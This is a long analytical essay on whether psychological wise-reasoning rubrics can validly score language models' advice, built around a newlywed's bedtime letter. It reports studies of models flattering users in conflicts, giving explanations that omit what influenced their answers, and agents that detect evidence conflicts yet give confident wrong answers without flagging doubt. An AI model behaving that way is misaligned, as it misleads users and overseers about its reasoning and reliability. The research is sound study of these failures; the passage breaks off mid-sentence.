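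Longer metacognitive prompts are often written for problems with a right answer. *Think²* (2026) includes one for multiple-choice questions on common-sense reasoning. Its steps are to clarify the central concept, identify why the other options might be distractors, re-evaluate the first choice, confirm the correct option and state a confidence level. The steps about distractors and the correct option don't apply to the bedtime letter, where the husband's wishes are part of the problem. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, these steps are ordinary metacognition, and perspectival metacognition would need others, such as asking whose account is missing.

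A researcher could also prompt the model for the rubric's features by telling it to admit what it doesn't know, set out both spouses' views and look for a compromise. No published experiment seems to have measured how this affects wise-reasoning scores. The composite score would very probably rise, since recent models list humility among the criteria when asked to write rubrics for moral dilemmas. But it would not be comparable with the human scores, because the Michigan interviewers never mentioned these features to their participants. Raters would also need to check, as Piran's rubric requires, whether the added sentences change the advice.

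### Hidden skill or mere compliance?

If adding one sentence to a prompt makes a model's answer wiser, the model apparently had the skill already and wasn't using it, since one sentence can't teach it very much. The human experiments can be read the same way, because a minute of thinking in the third person can't have taught anyone how to see both sides of an affair. The obvious objection is that the model merely followed instructions, and that it can produce humble sentences on request just as it can produce rhymes.

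This objection is strong when the prompt names the quality the researcher then measures. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) gives it some support. The paper studies models that revise biased answers when instructed to, and presents evidence that shallow patterns in the wording can guide these revisions. A model may therefore correct an answer without being able to diagnose what was wrong with it. The study does not conclude that all self-correction works this way.

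The objection is weaker when the prompt doesn't mention the quality. The most effective remedy that Dubois and colleagues tested used one model to turn the user's assertion into a question and a second model to answer it. The second model wasn't asked to be less agreeable, so obedience can't explain its more independent answers. The difference was that its prompt no longer asserted a belief.

SYCON-Bench provides similar evidence. When a model had failed to challenge a false belief hidden in a question, Hong and colleagues asked it directly whether the belief was true. Depending on the model, it correctly answered no in 51 to 75 per cent of these cases, so it had the relevant information but hadn't used it in the conversation. Both findings support the idea that models have an ability they don't always use, but the ability tested was recognising a falsehood or judging a claim independently.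 Nobody has shown the same for seeing a quarrel from both sides.

Complying with a prompt can also take skill. A model told to consider the husband's reasons can comply with a phrase that would fit any marriage, but it takes some skill to suggest a particular reason and a compromise that would address it. A prompted answer can therefore show what a model is capable of, but not how often it would do the same without the prompt or whether another prompt would stop it from doing so.

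HumaneBench addresses the last of these possibilities for a related set of qualities. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), it tests whether models uphold principles of humane technology, including when their instructions tell them to disregard those principles. It uses a graded rubric and reports human checks of its automated judgments. Researchers could test wise reasoning in the same way, with one instruction to consider everyone involved and another to take the user's side. If the scores are as easy to lower as to raise, the instruction controls the quality. The model has a more stable tendency towards wise reasoning if its scores are easy to raise but hard to lower.

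Changing the case while keeping the instruction the same would distinguish skill from compliance more clearly. Suppose the prompt always tells the model to look for a compromise, which is reasonable advice for the original letter. In a second version, the husband locks the bedroom door at ten and keeps the key. A model could follow the instruction by proposing that he unlock it on alternate nights. Telling the wife to get help would show more skill, because the letter no longer describes just a quarrel about bedtime.

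## Does a score mean the same for a model as for a person?

We can infer less about a model than about a person from a high wise-reasoning score. When someone discussing the headstone letter admits to having heard only one side, we take it as a sign of how they think and expect them to be fair in other quarrels too. A chatbot may make the same admission because advice in its training data often contains one. The admission may have no effect on what the chatbot recommends, though it could still help the reader.

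### From the text to the writer

Anyone who treats a score as evidence of wisdom relies on an argument like this:

1. The text shows features of wise reasoning, such as admitting uncertainty or looking for a compromise.
2. In people, those features come from a way of thinking about the problem.
3. That way of thinking also guides people's choices.
4. Therefore, whoever wrote the text will tend to choose well.

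Even for people, the argument supports only a modest prediction, because their scores are fairly weakly linked to well-being and cooperation. Applying the argument to a model also requires evidence that the features in its text come from something similar to what produces them in people, and that this affects what the model does.

This is the gap Grossmann mentioned to Robson, between showing something like wise reasoning and using it. Grossmann didn't propose a test, but Piran's distinction between mentioning a consideration and letting it shape the decision suggests one that doesn't require deciding whether models really think. A model shows wise reasoning if it writes that the husband may have his reasons. It also uses wise reasoning if its advice depends on what those reasons are, so that it recommends one thing when he can't sleep alone and another when he wants to control his wife.

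Readers easily overlook the difference. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind humanlike text, much as people see faces in clouds.

### Full marks for empty advice

Even the first step, from the score to the features, is less secure than it looks. Suppose a chatbot sends the newlywed this invented reply:

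"I have heard only one side of this, and I may be missing something important. You have good reasons for feeling as you do, and the other person probably feels just as strongly and has reasons too. People and relationships change, so what seems impossible to settle today may look different in a few months. You could look for a compromise. You could talk it through at a calm moment and, if that doesn't work, ask someone you both trust to help you reach an agreement."

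A lenient coder could give this reply 3 on all five dimensions of the BBC test, for a full 15. But the reply never mentions bedtime, and it would suit the quarrel over the headstone equally well. It gives the newlywed nothing to suggest to her husband that night. It would earn the same marks as an answer to the locked-door version of the letter, where advice to give something up could be dangerous.

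A stricter coder might require the husband's actual reasons before giving a 3 for perspectives. The chatbot could add a reason in one sentence, such as "he may sleep badly alone", and still not suggest anything she could propose.

Length makes high scores easier to reach. Zhong, Song and Li (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess Human-like Cognitive Abilities*, a review of 101 studies, point out that creativity tests often reward the number of ideas and the amount of detail, which favours systems that can keep producing text. Wise-reasoning rubrics have a similar weakness. As a simplified example, suppose each sentence has a 10 per cent chance of showing a particular feature, whatever the other sentences contain. An answer with *n* sentences then shows that feature at least once with probability

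1 − 0.9^*n*.

If each sentence independently has a 10 per cent chance of showing a given feature of wise reasoning, the feature has a 41 per cent chance of appearing in a five-sentence answer and an 88 per cent chance of appearing in a twenty-sentence one. With five such features to find, a coder would on average find about two in the short answer and more than four in the long one, although the long answer's individual sentences are no wiser.

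Longer answers also scored higher in the Michigan interviews, but people who talked for longer may have had more to say. How much a model writes depends largely on its training and on the prompt. Giving people and models the same word limit would remove much of the effect of length on the comparison. Dividing the score by the number of words would overcorrect, because describing a second point of view takes extra words.

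### Familiar letters and a practised style

Even if the features really are in the text, the model may be repeating a discussion from its training data, such as Abby's reply to the headstone letter, as Johnson and colleagues warn. This contamination could also come from research papers on wise reasoning, which list its dimensions and give examples of high-scoring answers. Zhong and colleagues raise the same concern about the standard creativity tests, which have circulated widely.

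Researchers could estimate how much familiarity with the published letters raises a model's score by writing new letters that match them in length and type of conflict, then giving both sets to people and models. Suppose a model averages 2.4 on the old letters and 1.9 on the new ones, while people who have read neither set average 1.5 on both. The two sets are then about equally hard, and the model's extra half point on the old letters probably comes from familiarity with them. This is separate from general familiarity with family quarrels, which people also have and which we want advisers to use.

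Testing with new letters doesn't address the other possibility, that training has taught the model a style. Johnson and colleagues note that developers typically train models on the quality of their outputs rather than their reasoning, so an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. If judges like balanced prose, a model can learn to write it whether or not it has weighed the considerations it mentions.

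Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for signs of this using a different scoring scheme developed for people. It comes from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who sorted people's reasons for moral decisions into six stages, from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Thirteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered six classic dilemmas, and other language models assigned a stage to each answer.

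| Stage | Models' answers | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 (rules and social order) | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The average stage hardly varied with the dilemma, ranging from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by letting one die. Asking the models to answer as moral philosophers made no significant difference either. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that training has taught the models to talk like people with mature moral judgment, without the development that leads people to talk that way.

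The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. When most answers are near the top of the scale, the averages can't differ much between dilemmas, even if the advice does. The training data may also contain more abstract moral argument than most adults produce in an interview. Kasat and colleagues compared three types of training and found no significant effect on the stage (*p* = .065), so the evidence that training is responsible is indirect.

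### Reasons that leave something out

A model's explanation can also omit what influenced its answer. Researchers usually test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used this test. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases in that study, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

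Young repeated the test on twelve models whose developers have released the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The models' rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and the average was 53.9 per cent when the hint was the user's own opinion. A chatbot could therefore side with the newlywed because she sounds upset, then write a balanced explanation that doesn't mention her tone. A coder would give the chatbot credit for reasoning that may have had little to do with its verdict.

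Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking traces but only about 28.6 per cent of their answers. This matters because a wise-reasoning coder normally reads only the answer.

The exact figures are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such influences significantly more often than other models do. Even when a model leaves out an influence, the reasons it states may still have affected its answer. But these experiments show that a coder can't assume an explanation is a complete record of how the model reached its answer.

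### Reasons and choices

Even if a model's reasons are sincere in some sense, they may not guide what it chooses. Kasat and colleagues compared the stage of each model's reasoning with the action it recommended. The two were strongly associated overall (Cramér's *V* = .61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that looked more typical of a lower stage.

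A choice may not have a stage at all. In one of the dilemmas, a man named Heinz could steal a drug to save his dying wife either out of self-interest or because he puts life above property, and the theft would be the same. The overall association is therefore easier to interpret than the mismatches, and it suggests that most models' reasons and choices broadly agree, at least when a prompt asks for both.

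*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, the study of disability assessments mentioned earlier, found no link between self-reported humility and consistent decisions. This is weak evidence that humility makes no difference, because the study tested only seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the models' humility scores were nearly identical (standard deviation 1.99, against 8.05 for the human experts). With so little variation, even a real link would be hard to detect.

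### A roadmap for moral competence

Machine ethics researchers face much the same problem. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and several co-authors distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them based on morally relevant considerations). They set out a roadmap for testing moral competence and identify three problems in measuring it.

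They call the first the facsimile problem. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises it, a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. The remedy is to test models on unfamiliar cases in which imitation leads to the wrong answer. One of their examples, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, involves artificial insemination and very complicated family relationships.

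Moral multidimensionality is the problem that many considerations bear on a decision, and which ones matter depends on the context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not to keep a surprise party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore want tests that vary both relevant and irrelevant details. They also want to vary the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

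The third problem is moral pluralism. Norms differ across cultures and areas of life, so a model used around the world can't be judged by one answer key. Haas and colleagues suggest that this may require an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

Their approach would work well for wise reasoning. The invented changes below show how it could apply to the bedtime letter.

| Change to the letter | What should happen to the advice |
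|---|---|
| The couple have different names | Nothing |
| The wife writes on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | Nothing |
| The husband gets up at five for work | It should take his sleep into account |
| The husband locks the bedroom door at ten and keeps the key | It should put her safety before a compromise |
| The couple live with his parents, who expect everyone to be in bed by ten | Reasonable advisers from different cultures may disagree |

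The formulaic reply would pass the first two tests and fail the next two. A coder who applies the rubric to a single letter can't detect this, because they never see what the model would have written if the facts had been different.

Other researchers are developing parts of this approach. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model identifies the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter morally. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues object that many tests point out the morally important facts, so the model doesn't have to find them. They also score whether a model recognises that it needs more information, which is close to the rubric's "limits of knowledge".

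### What happened when researchers changed the tasks

Zhong and colleagues conclude from their review that models often match or beat people on standard psychological tasks, but that performance falls sharply when the tasks change. They also tested how irrelevant changes affect a fairly recent model, GPT-5.4, run without its thinking mode. The results are more favourable to the model than their conclusion suggests.

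GPT-5.4 was tested on altered versions of tasks from four studies in which earlier models had done well. The alterations changed details such as names, wording, order or irrelevant information but kept the logic the same. GPT-5.4 averaged 81.97 out of 100 on verbal creativity. It scored 92.86 per cent on working memory and executive function, 88.46 per cent on neurocognitive tasks, and 20 out of 20 on questions about what people believe about one another's beliefs. It made most of its mistakes on tasks that required it to retain earlier information while updating it.

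They also repeated ten studies in which earlier models had done badly. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 92.7 per cent of the questions about what characters know and believe in one set of short stories. It was less reliable at inferring people's beliefs from their actions. The newlywed's adviser has to make this kind of inference, because the newlywed's letter describes what her husband does but not why. In a memory task, the model could tell whether two sentences were related, but didn't use this to predict which pairs would be easier to remember. That resembles Grossmann's gap between showing and using, though none of these tasks measures wise reasoning.

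The results make it less likely that a current model's high score depends on the exact wording of a published task. They don't rule out a fixed style, because a model that gave everyone the same formulaic reply would also have stable scores. Researchers also need to check that the model's advice changes when an important fact does.

### Does it matter where good advice comes from?

The newlywed may not care about any of this. If a chatbot suggests that her husband sleeps badly until she comes to bed, and he confirms it, the suggestion has helped her regardless of what produced it. Grossmann is more interested in practical uses like this. He told Robson that he had considered creating an AI "devil's advocate" that would push people to explore other views of a troubling situation, and a tool could do that without being wise.

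Human explanations may not be accurate records either. Johnson and colleagues describe two views of how people explain their thinking: they observe some of their own mental strategies and report them, or they see what they have decided and work backwards to a plausible story, which may be wrong. Such stories can still be useful because they constrain what people think and do next. For example, someone who says they want to hear Dawn's side before deciding about the headstone has given themselves a reason to ring her.

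Something similar may be true of models. A chatbot generates text from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier sentences, so a sentence about the husband's sleep can influence the advice that follows. But the influence normally ends with the conversation, unless the system stores the text and reuses it.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a model's answer simply because its explanation may be made up. But it doesn't make human and model scores equivalent, because the human scores never depended on people's explanations being accurate. Psychologists compared those scores with things like the quality of people's relationships, and the correlations would hold even if every explanation were invented afterwards. Those correlations were found in people, so scores for models need their own evidence.

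| Use of the score | Does the reply support it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two drafts of advice | Yes, if someone also checks that the advice is specific and safe |
| Checking whether a devil's advocate offers other viewpoints | Yes, because the user needs only the text |
| Claiming that a model is wiser than people | No, only that its answers score higher |
| Finding out why a model reached its verdict | No, because the explanation may leave out what influenced it |
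| Deciding whether an agent should control the newlyweds' lamps and locks | No, because this depends on what the agent does |

The score could mislead even someone using it to choose between drafts. The formulaic reply could get 15 points, while GPT-4's real answer got 6, but only GPT-4's answer included the suggestion that the newlywed and her husband could agree to go to bed at different times.

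## Do models decide wisely when no one asks for wise reasoning?

Models don't reliably decide wisely when nobody asks them to. When researchers tested them on quarrels, models often took the user's side where most people wouldn't, and often sided with whichever party told the story. Agents detected conflicts in their evidence, then gave wrong answers without mentioning them. But models chose to help others more often than people did, and recent models' decisions on moral dilemmas were fairly stable when the models could answer in their own words.

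None of these studies scored the answers on a wise-reasoning rubric, so they are only indirect evidence about the scores. They show how models behave in situations that call for wise reasoning, but not whether a model with a higher score would have behaved better.

Each dimension of Grossmann's rubric has a rough counterpart in behaviour that researchers can observe without it.

| Dimension | A behaviour that resembles it | How the two differ |
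|---|---|---|
| Multiple perspectives | Reaching the same verdict on a quarrel whichever party describes it | An adviser can be even-handed without imagining anyone's reasons |
| Resolution of the conflict | Leaving the user more willing to make peace | The rubric scores the advice, whatever its effect |
| Limits of knowledge | Telling the user that an answer may be wrong | The best tests use factual questions |
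| Search for compromise | Finding terms when two people give conflicting instructions | The terms may favour one of them |
| Possibility of change | Revising a verdict after hearing another view | The rubric concerns change in the people who are quarrelling |

The rubric doesn't cover consistency, because coders read one answer at a time.

### Siding with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama.

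| What users wrote | Prompts | How often models endorsed the action | How often people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for everyday advice | 3,027 | About 48 percentage points more often than people | 39% |
| Reddit posts about a conflict in which the writer was at fault, according to other users | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document | 6,560 | 47% | – |

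The Reddit posts come from "Am I the Asshole?", a forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. The human rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts whose writers had been voted in the wrong. The Reddit result bears most directly on wise reasoning because the users had also heard only one side, yet could tell from that account that the writer was at fault. The models missed this, or didn't say it, about half the time.

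The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49 per cent more often than humans did. This seems to be the average of three differences of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, so it doesn't mean that models affirmed users about one and a half times as often. The rates for advice and for harmful acts exclude answers that took no clear position. For the typical model, this left only answers to 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. A model could therefore avoid taking sides most of the time and still have a high affirmation rate.

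### What agreement does to a quarrel

The same researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how such answers affect the people who receive them. In the first two, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had blamed for a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed that person's actions or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

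Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was after endorsement than after criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral style of reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
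| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the warmth of the reply nor its supposed author changed these effects significantly. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Seventy-five per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement.

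The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. This links sycophancy to a feature that Grossmann's coders score, but the finding comes from an exploratory analysis. The experiments didn't vary perspective-taking on its own, so it's unclear whether leaving out the other person's perspective made participants less willing to apologise.

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more willing to return for more advice. This is a problem for studies that judge advice by readers' preferences, such as those comparing models with newspaper columnists, because readers may prefer a reply that makes their quarrel harder to settle.

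The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much the endorsement hardened people's attitudes and how much the criticism softened them. The ratings also record only what people intended just after reading or chatting, and nobody checked whether they apologised. The effect on willingness to repair a real conflict was a third as large as in the first experiment, but a single conversation still made a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale.

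### Siding with both parties

Endorsing the user is sometimes right, and a vote on Reddit doesn't prove who was at fault. A test that depends less on the vote is to describe the same quarrel to a model from each side, in separate conversations. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,591 quarrels from the same Reddit forum. They took posts whose writers the forum had cleared, then had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's point of view. Each model had to judge the narrator either at fault or not at fault. On average, the 11 models tested cleared both narrators in 48 per cent of pairs.

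This isn't necessarily a sign of flattery. A model that cleared 69 per cent of narrators at random would clear both in 48 per cent of pairs (.69 × .69). Models also differ in leniency. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's first verdict on the writers of 1,000 Reddit posts was not at fault 78.8 per cent of the time in one set of debates and 84.9 per cent in another, compared with about 55 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that clears everyone can't help decide who should apologise, whether the cause is flattery or leniency.

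The benchmark also permits only two verdicts, so a model that thinks neither party did anything wrong can say so only by clearing both, which counts as sycophancy. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week student project, found that 52 per cent of the retold stories had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points. The rate remained substantial, so poor retelling explains only part of it.

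Klem and Peters (November 2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They gave 1,000 of the pairs to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using both the public chat websites and the programming interface (API) through which researchers usually test models. Each model's results differed significantly between the website and the API.

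ChatGPT cleared both parties 24.2 percentage points more often on its website than through the API. DeepSeek cleared both less often on its website, in 43.0 per cent of pairs compared with 82.3 per cent through the API. Chance variation is unlikely to explain these differences, since the websites gave the same result for a pair in all three attempts 91.4 per cent of the time. The study can't show which feature of the websites is responsible. But the API results alone would give readers the wrong idea of what users of DeepSeek's website receive.

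### Answering "no" and doing nothing

An adviser can also give a single user inconsistent advice. Suppose the newlywed from the BBC test asks a chatbot "Should I go to bed when my husband does?" and, on another day, "Should I stay up after he goes to bed?" If the chatbot answers no both times, at least one answer is useless to her.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found this pattern in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models and people matched questions about moral dilemmas. Some dilemmas came from earlier research and history, and others were everyday conflicts based on Reddit posts. On the everyday conflicts, people's decisions differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points depending on whether a choice required a "yes" or a "no", according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs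 For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models' decisions differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

The models also showed a strong omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. People have a milder form of this bias. One question was about a job that a person hates but that helps many others. When helping others required action, both people and models chose to help about half the time. When helping meant carrying on as before, people still chose it about half the time, while the models chose it 99.25 per cent of the time on average.

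This bias could matter in a marriage. A model may advise a wife to leave a difficult subject alone if she asks whether to raise it, but to carry on if she asks whether to stop raising it. Each answer could include careful remarks about both spouses, and a coder would have no reason to suspect that the advice depended on what she was already doing.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that models were more altruistic than 285 American participants in dilemmas that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. These dilemmas resemble the public goods game in which people who reasoned more wisely gave more when they had to take their time. But if models help mainly when helping means leaving things as they are, some of their generosity may be omission bias.

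Dolan also describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned for chatbot use had both the omission bias and the yes–no bias, while the version without fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. This suggests that fine-tuning Llama for chatbot use introduced or amplified the biases, although such training may not explain the biases in the other models.

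Later studies suggest that the yes–no bias comes partly from the question's format. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" in English increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model.

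Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated two possible causes by asking ten recent models about twenty dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. The usual measure of the bias, *d*, is how often a model chooses a course of action when that takes a "yes", minus how often it chooses the same course when that takes a "no". Huang measured this with "yes" printed first (*d*₁) and with "no" printed first (*d*₂), then calculated

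effect of the word = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

effect of the position = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2.

With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to choose the same course of action when choosing it meant saying "yes" (*d*₁ = −0.91). The word "yes" accounted for 70 of those points and the option's position in the list for the other 21. The model seemed to be avoiding the word "yes" and the first option, so we can learn little about its moral views from these answers.

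A small difference on the usual measure doesn't guarantee good judgement either. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −0.08 on that measure when run without reasoning. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and balanced their order, the model still leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42, out of a maximum of 1. Claude Opus 5's biases were all small at maximum reasoning, but newer models were not consistently better than older ones.

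Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text, which a second model then classified. These decisions agreed well with the models' ratings of how acceptable each course of action was (median *r* = .87). This is encouraging for ordinary advice, which is rarely a single word, because it suggests that models' views on a dilemma can be fairly stable, at least when the description stays the same. Huang didn't vary the stories, so the result doesn't show whether a model would keep its view after hearing from the other party. It also doesn't show whether the models have omission bias.

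### Sounding unsure and admitting doubt

Models can use intellectually humble wording without showing humility in their judgement. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examines 72 answers by GPT, Claude and Gemini models about ambiguous social situations. In 63 of them (87.5 per cent), the model used words such as "maybe" or "possibly" but built the answer around one favoured interpretation. Claude did this in 22 of its 24 answers. A coder who gave credit for "maybe" would give most of these answers some credit for recognising the limits of knowledge.

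The ELEPHANT benchmark treats similar wording as a fault under its indirectness measure, which counts answers that hedge or make vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance. Models did this in 84 per cent of their answers to requests for advice, and people in 21 per cent. The sentence "it may depend on what he meant" could therefore raise a model's wise-reasoning score and also count as evidence of sycophancy. Which judgement is fairer depends on whether his meaning was unclear, and counting cautious phrases cannot establish that.

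Factual questions are easier to judge because they have right answers. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested AI agents on research questions to which the underlying model confidently believed a wrong answer. The agents could search the web or run code, so they had a chance to find evidence against that belief. Three scores describe what they did next:

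- *Identify* measures how well the agent recognised a conflict while working. It is an F1 score, so agents lose marks both for missing conflicts and for seeing them in control questions.
- *Solve* is how often an agent that had recognised a conflict went on to use a tool again, without repeating an earlier call, and then finished its answer.
- *Escalate* is the share of wrong final answers in which the agent told the user that it might be wrong or that something remained unresolved.

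Claude Code, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90.0 for Identify on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions. It answered 55 per cent of the 116 conflict questions correctly and got about 52 wrong. It expressed no doubt in any of the wrong answers, so its Escalate score was 0. The agent had often recognised a conflict while working, but someone who read only the final answer would have had no warning.

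Across the agents and question sets, admissions of doubt were less common where accuracy was higher. An agent running on the small model Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B admitted doubt in 41 per cent of its wrong BrowseComp answers, but got only 8 per cent of the questions right. Sun and colleagues suggest that training and benchmarks may discourage such admissions, because a model can score a point by guessing confidently but not by answering "I don't know". Their experiments don't test this explanation.

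To test whether the agents could admit doubt when told to, the researchers added a short instruction to consider other interpretations of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. The table shows the results on MoNaCo, whose questions require information from many documents.

| Underlying model | Admitted doubt when wrong: before | After | Accuracy: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
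| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 38.8% | 38.8% | 30.2% | 11.1% |

Three of the four agents could express far more doubt than they normally did. The "before" columns are the better guide to everyday use, since few users think to add such an instruction. The "after" columns don't show that the agents got better at recognising their mistakes. Escalate counts only wrong answers, so an agent that added "I may be wrong" to every answer would score 100.

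The scores also depend on GPT-5's judgement of the answers. Three people independently labelled 50 final answers, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority label on 72 per cent (kappa .43). That agreement is too weak to support fine comparisons between agents, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a change from 1.6 to 60.7 per cent.

### Compromises and changes of mind

There is less evidence on compromise. Suppose the newlyweds have equal authority over the agent that runs their home, and he tells it to turn off the bedroom lamp at ten while she tells it to leave the lamp on until midnight. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) studies similar conflicts, in which two people with equal authority give a model incompatible instructions about its answer. The models followed one person and ignored the other in 45 per cent of cases, combined the two instructions in 30 per cent, answered each person separately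 in 23 per cent, and refused in 2 per cent.

Some of the compromises favoured one side. When the conflict was over the style of language, 45 per cent of them leaned towards the person who wanted plain words. Similarly, a coder might credit an agent with compromising if it turned the lamp off at a quarter past ten, even though the wife would get only fifteen minutes of the two extra hours she wanted.

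Models can at least change their verdicts. In the debates over Reddit posts, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed immediately on 66.1 per cent of cases and in later rounds on another 24.5 per cent, which required at least one of them to revise its verdict. These revisions could reflect openness to a better argument or just giving in, and the rate of agreement doesn't show which.

### Scoring the answer and the verdict together

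Combining the rubric with the two-sided test would give more direct evidence. Researchers could write two letters about each of 100 disputes, one from each party, with the same facts in both. They would give each letter to the model in a separate conversation, without mentioning wise reasoning. Coders would then score all 200 answers on the five dimensions of the BBC test, from 0 to 15 in total, without seeing the two answers to a dispute together. A different reader would record whether each answer holds the first party, the second, both or neither mainly responsible, or reaches no verdict. The two verdicts on a dispute are compatible if they assign responsibility in the same way.

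The invented answers below show how two high-scoring answers can have incompatible verdicts. The newlywed receives this one:

"I don't know how well your husband sleeps, and he may feel lonely going to bed by himself. That could change as you both settle into the marriage. But your bedtime is yours to decide, and he is wrong to insist. I'd tell him tonight that you'll go to bed with him twice a week."

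Her husband, writing separately, receives this one:

"I don't know what your wife does with her evenings, and she may need the time alone. That could change as you both settle into the marriage. But going to bed together is a reasonable thing to want, and she is wrong to keep refusing. Tell her tonight that you'd like her to come to bed with you five times a week."

Each answer mentions a gap in the chatbot's knowledge, the other spouse's possible reasons and the possibility of change, then proposes a compromise and a first step. A coder could give each 12 points or more. But one spouse's answer supports twice a week and the other's supports five times, so if the couple follow the advice, they will start a new argument about which is fair.

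Suppose two models take the full test. They have the same average rubric score, and each produces 70 pairs in which both answers score at least 12. The figures are invented.

| | Model X: compatible verdicts | Model Y: compatible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 70 pairs in which both answers scored 12 or more | 30 (43%) | 38 (54%) |
| 30 other pairs | 14 (47%) | 6 (20%) |
| All 100 pairs | 44 | 44 |

Models X and Y have the same average score and the same overall rate of compatibility, so a report that gave only those figures would miss how they differ. Model X's high-scoring answers are no more consistent than its others, so its rubric scores don't predict whether it will judge a dispute even-handedly. Model Y's high-scoring answers are much more consistent than its others, although the answers in nearly half of those pairs still contradict each other.

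With 100 disputes, only a large difference would be clear. The gap between Model Y's two groups is 34 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 18 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For Model X the margin is about 21 points, so a moderate link between scores and consistency could still exist.

The overall rate needs a baseline as well. Imagine that a model ignores the facts, always blames one party, and sides with whoever is writing with probability *q*. Its verdicts are compatible only when it supports the writer of one letter and not the writer of the other, which happens with probability

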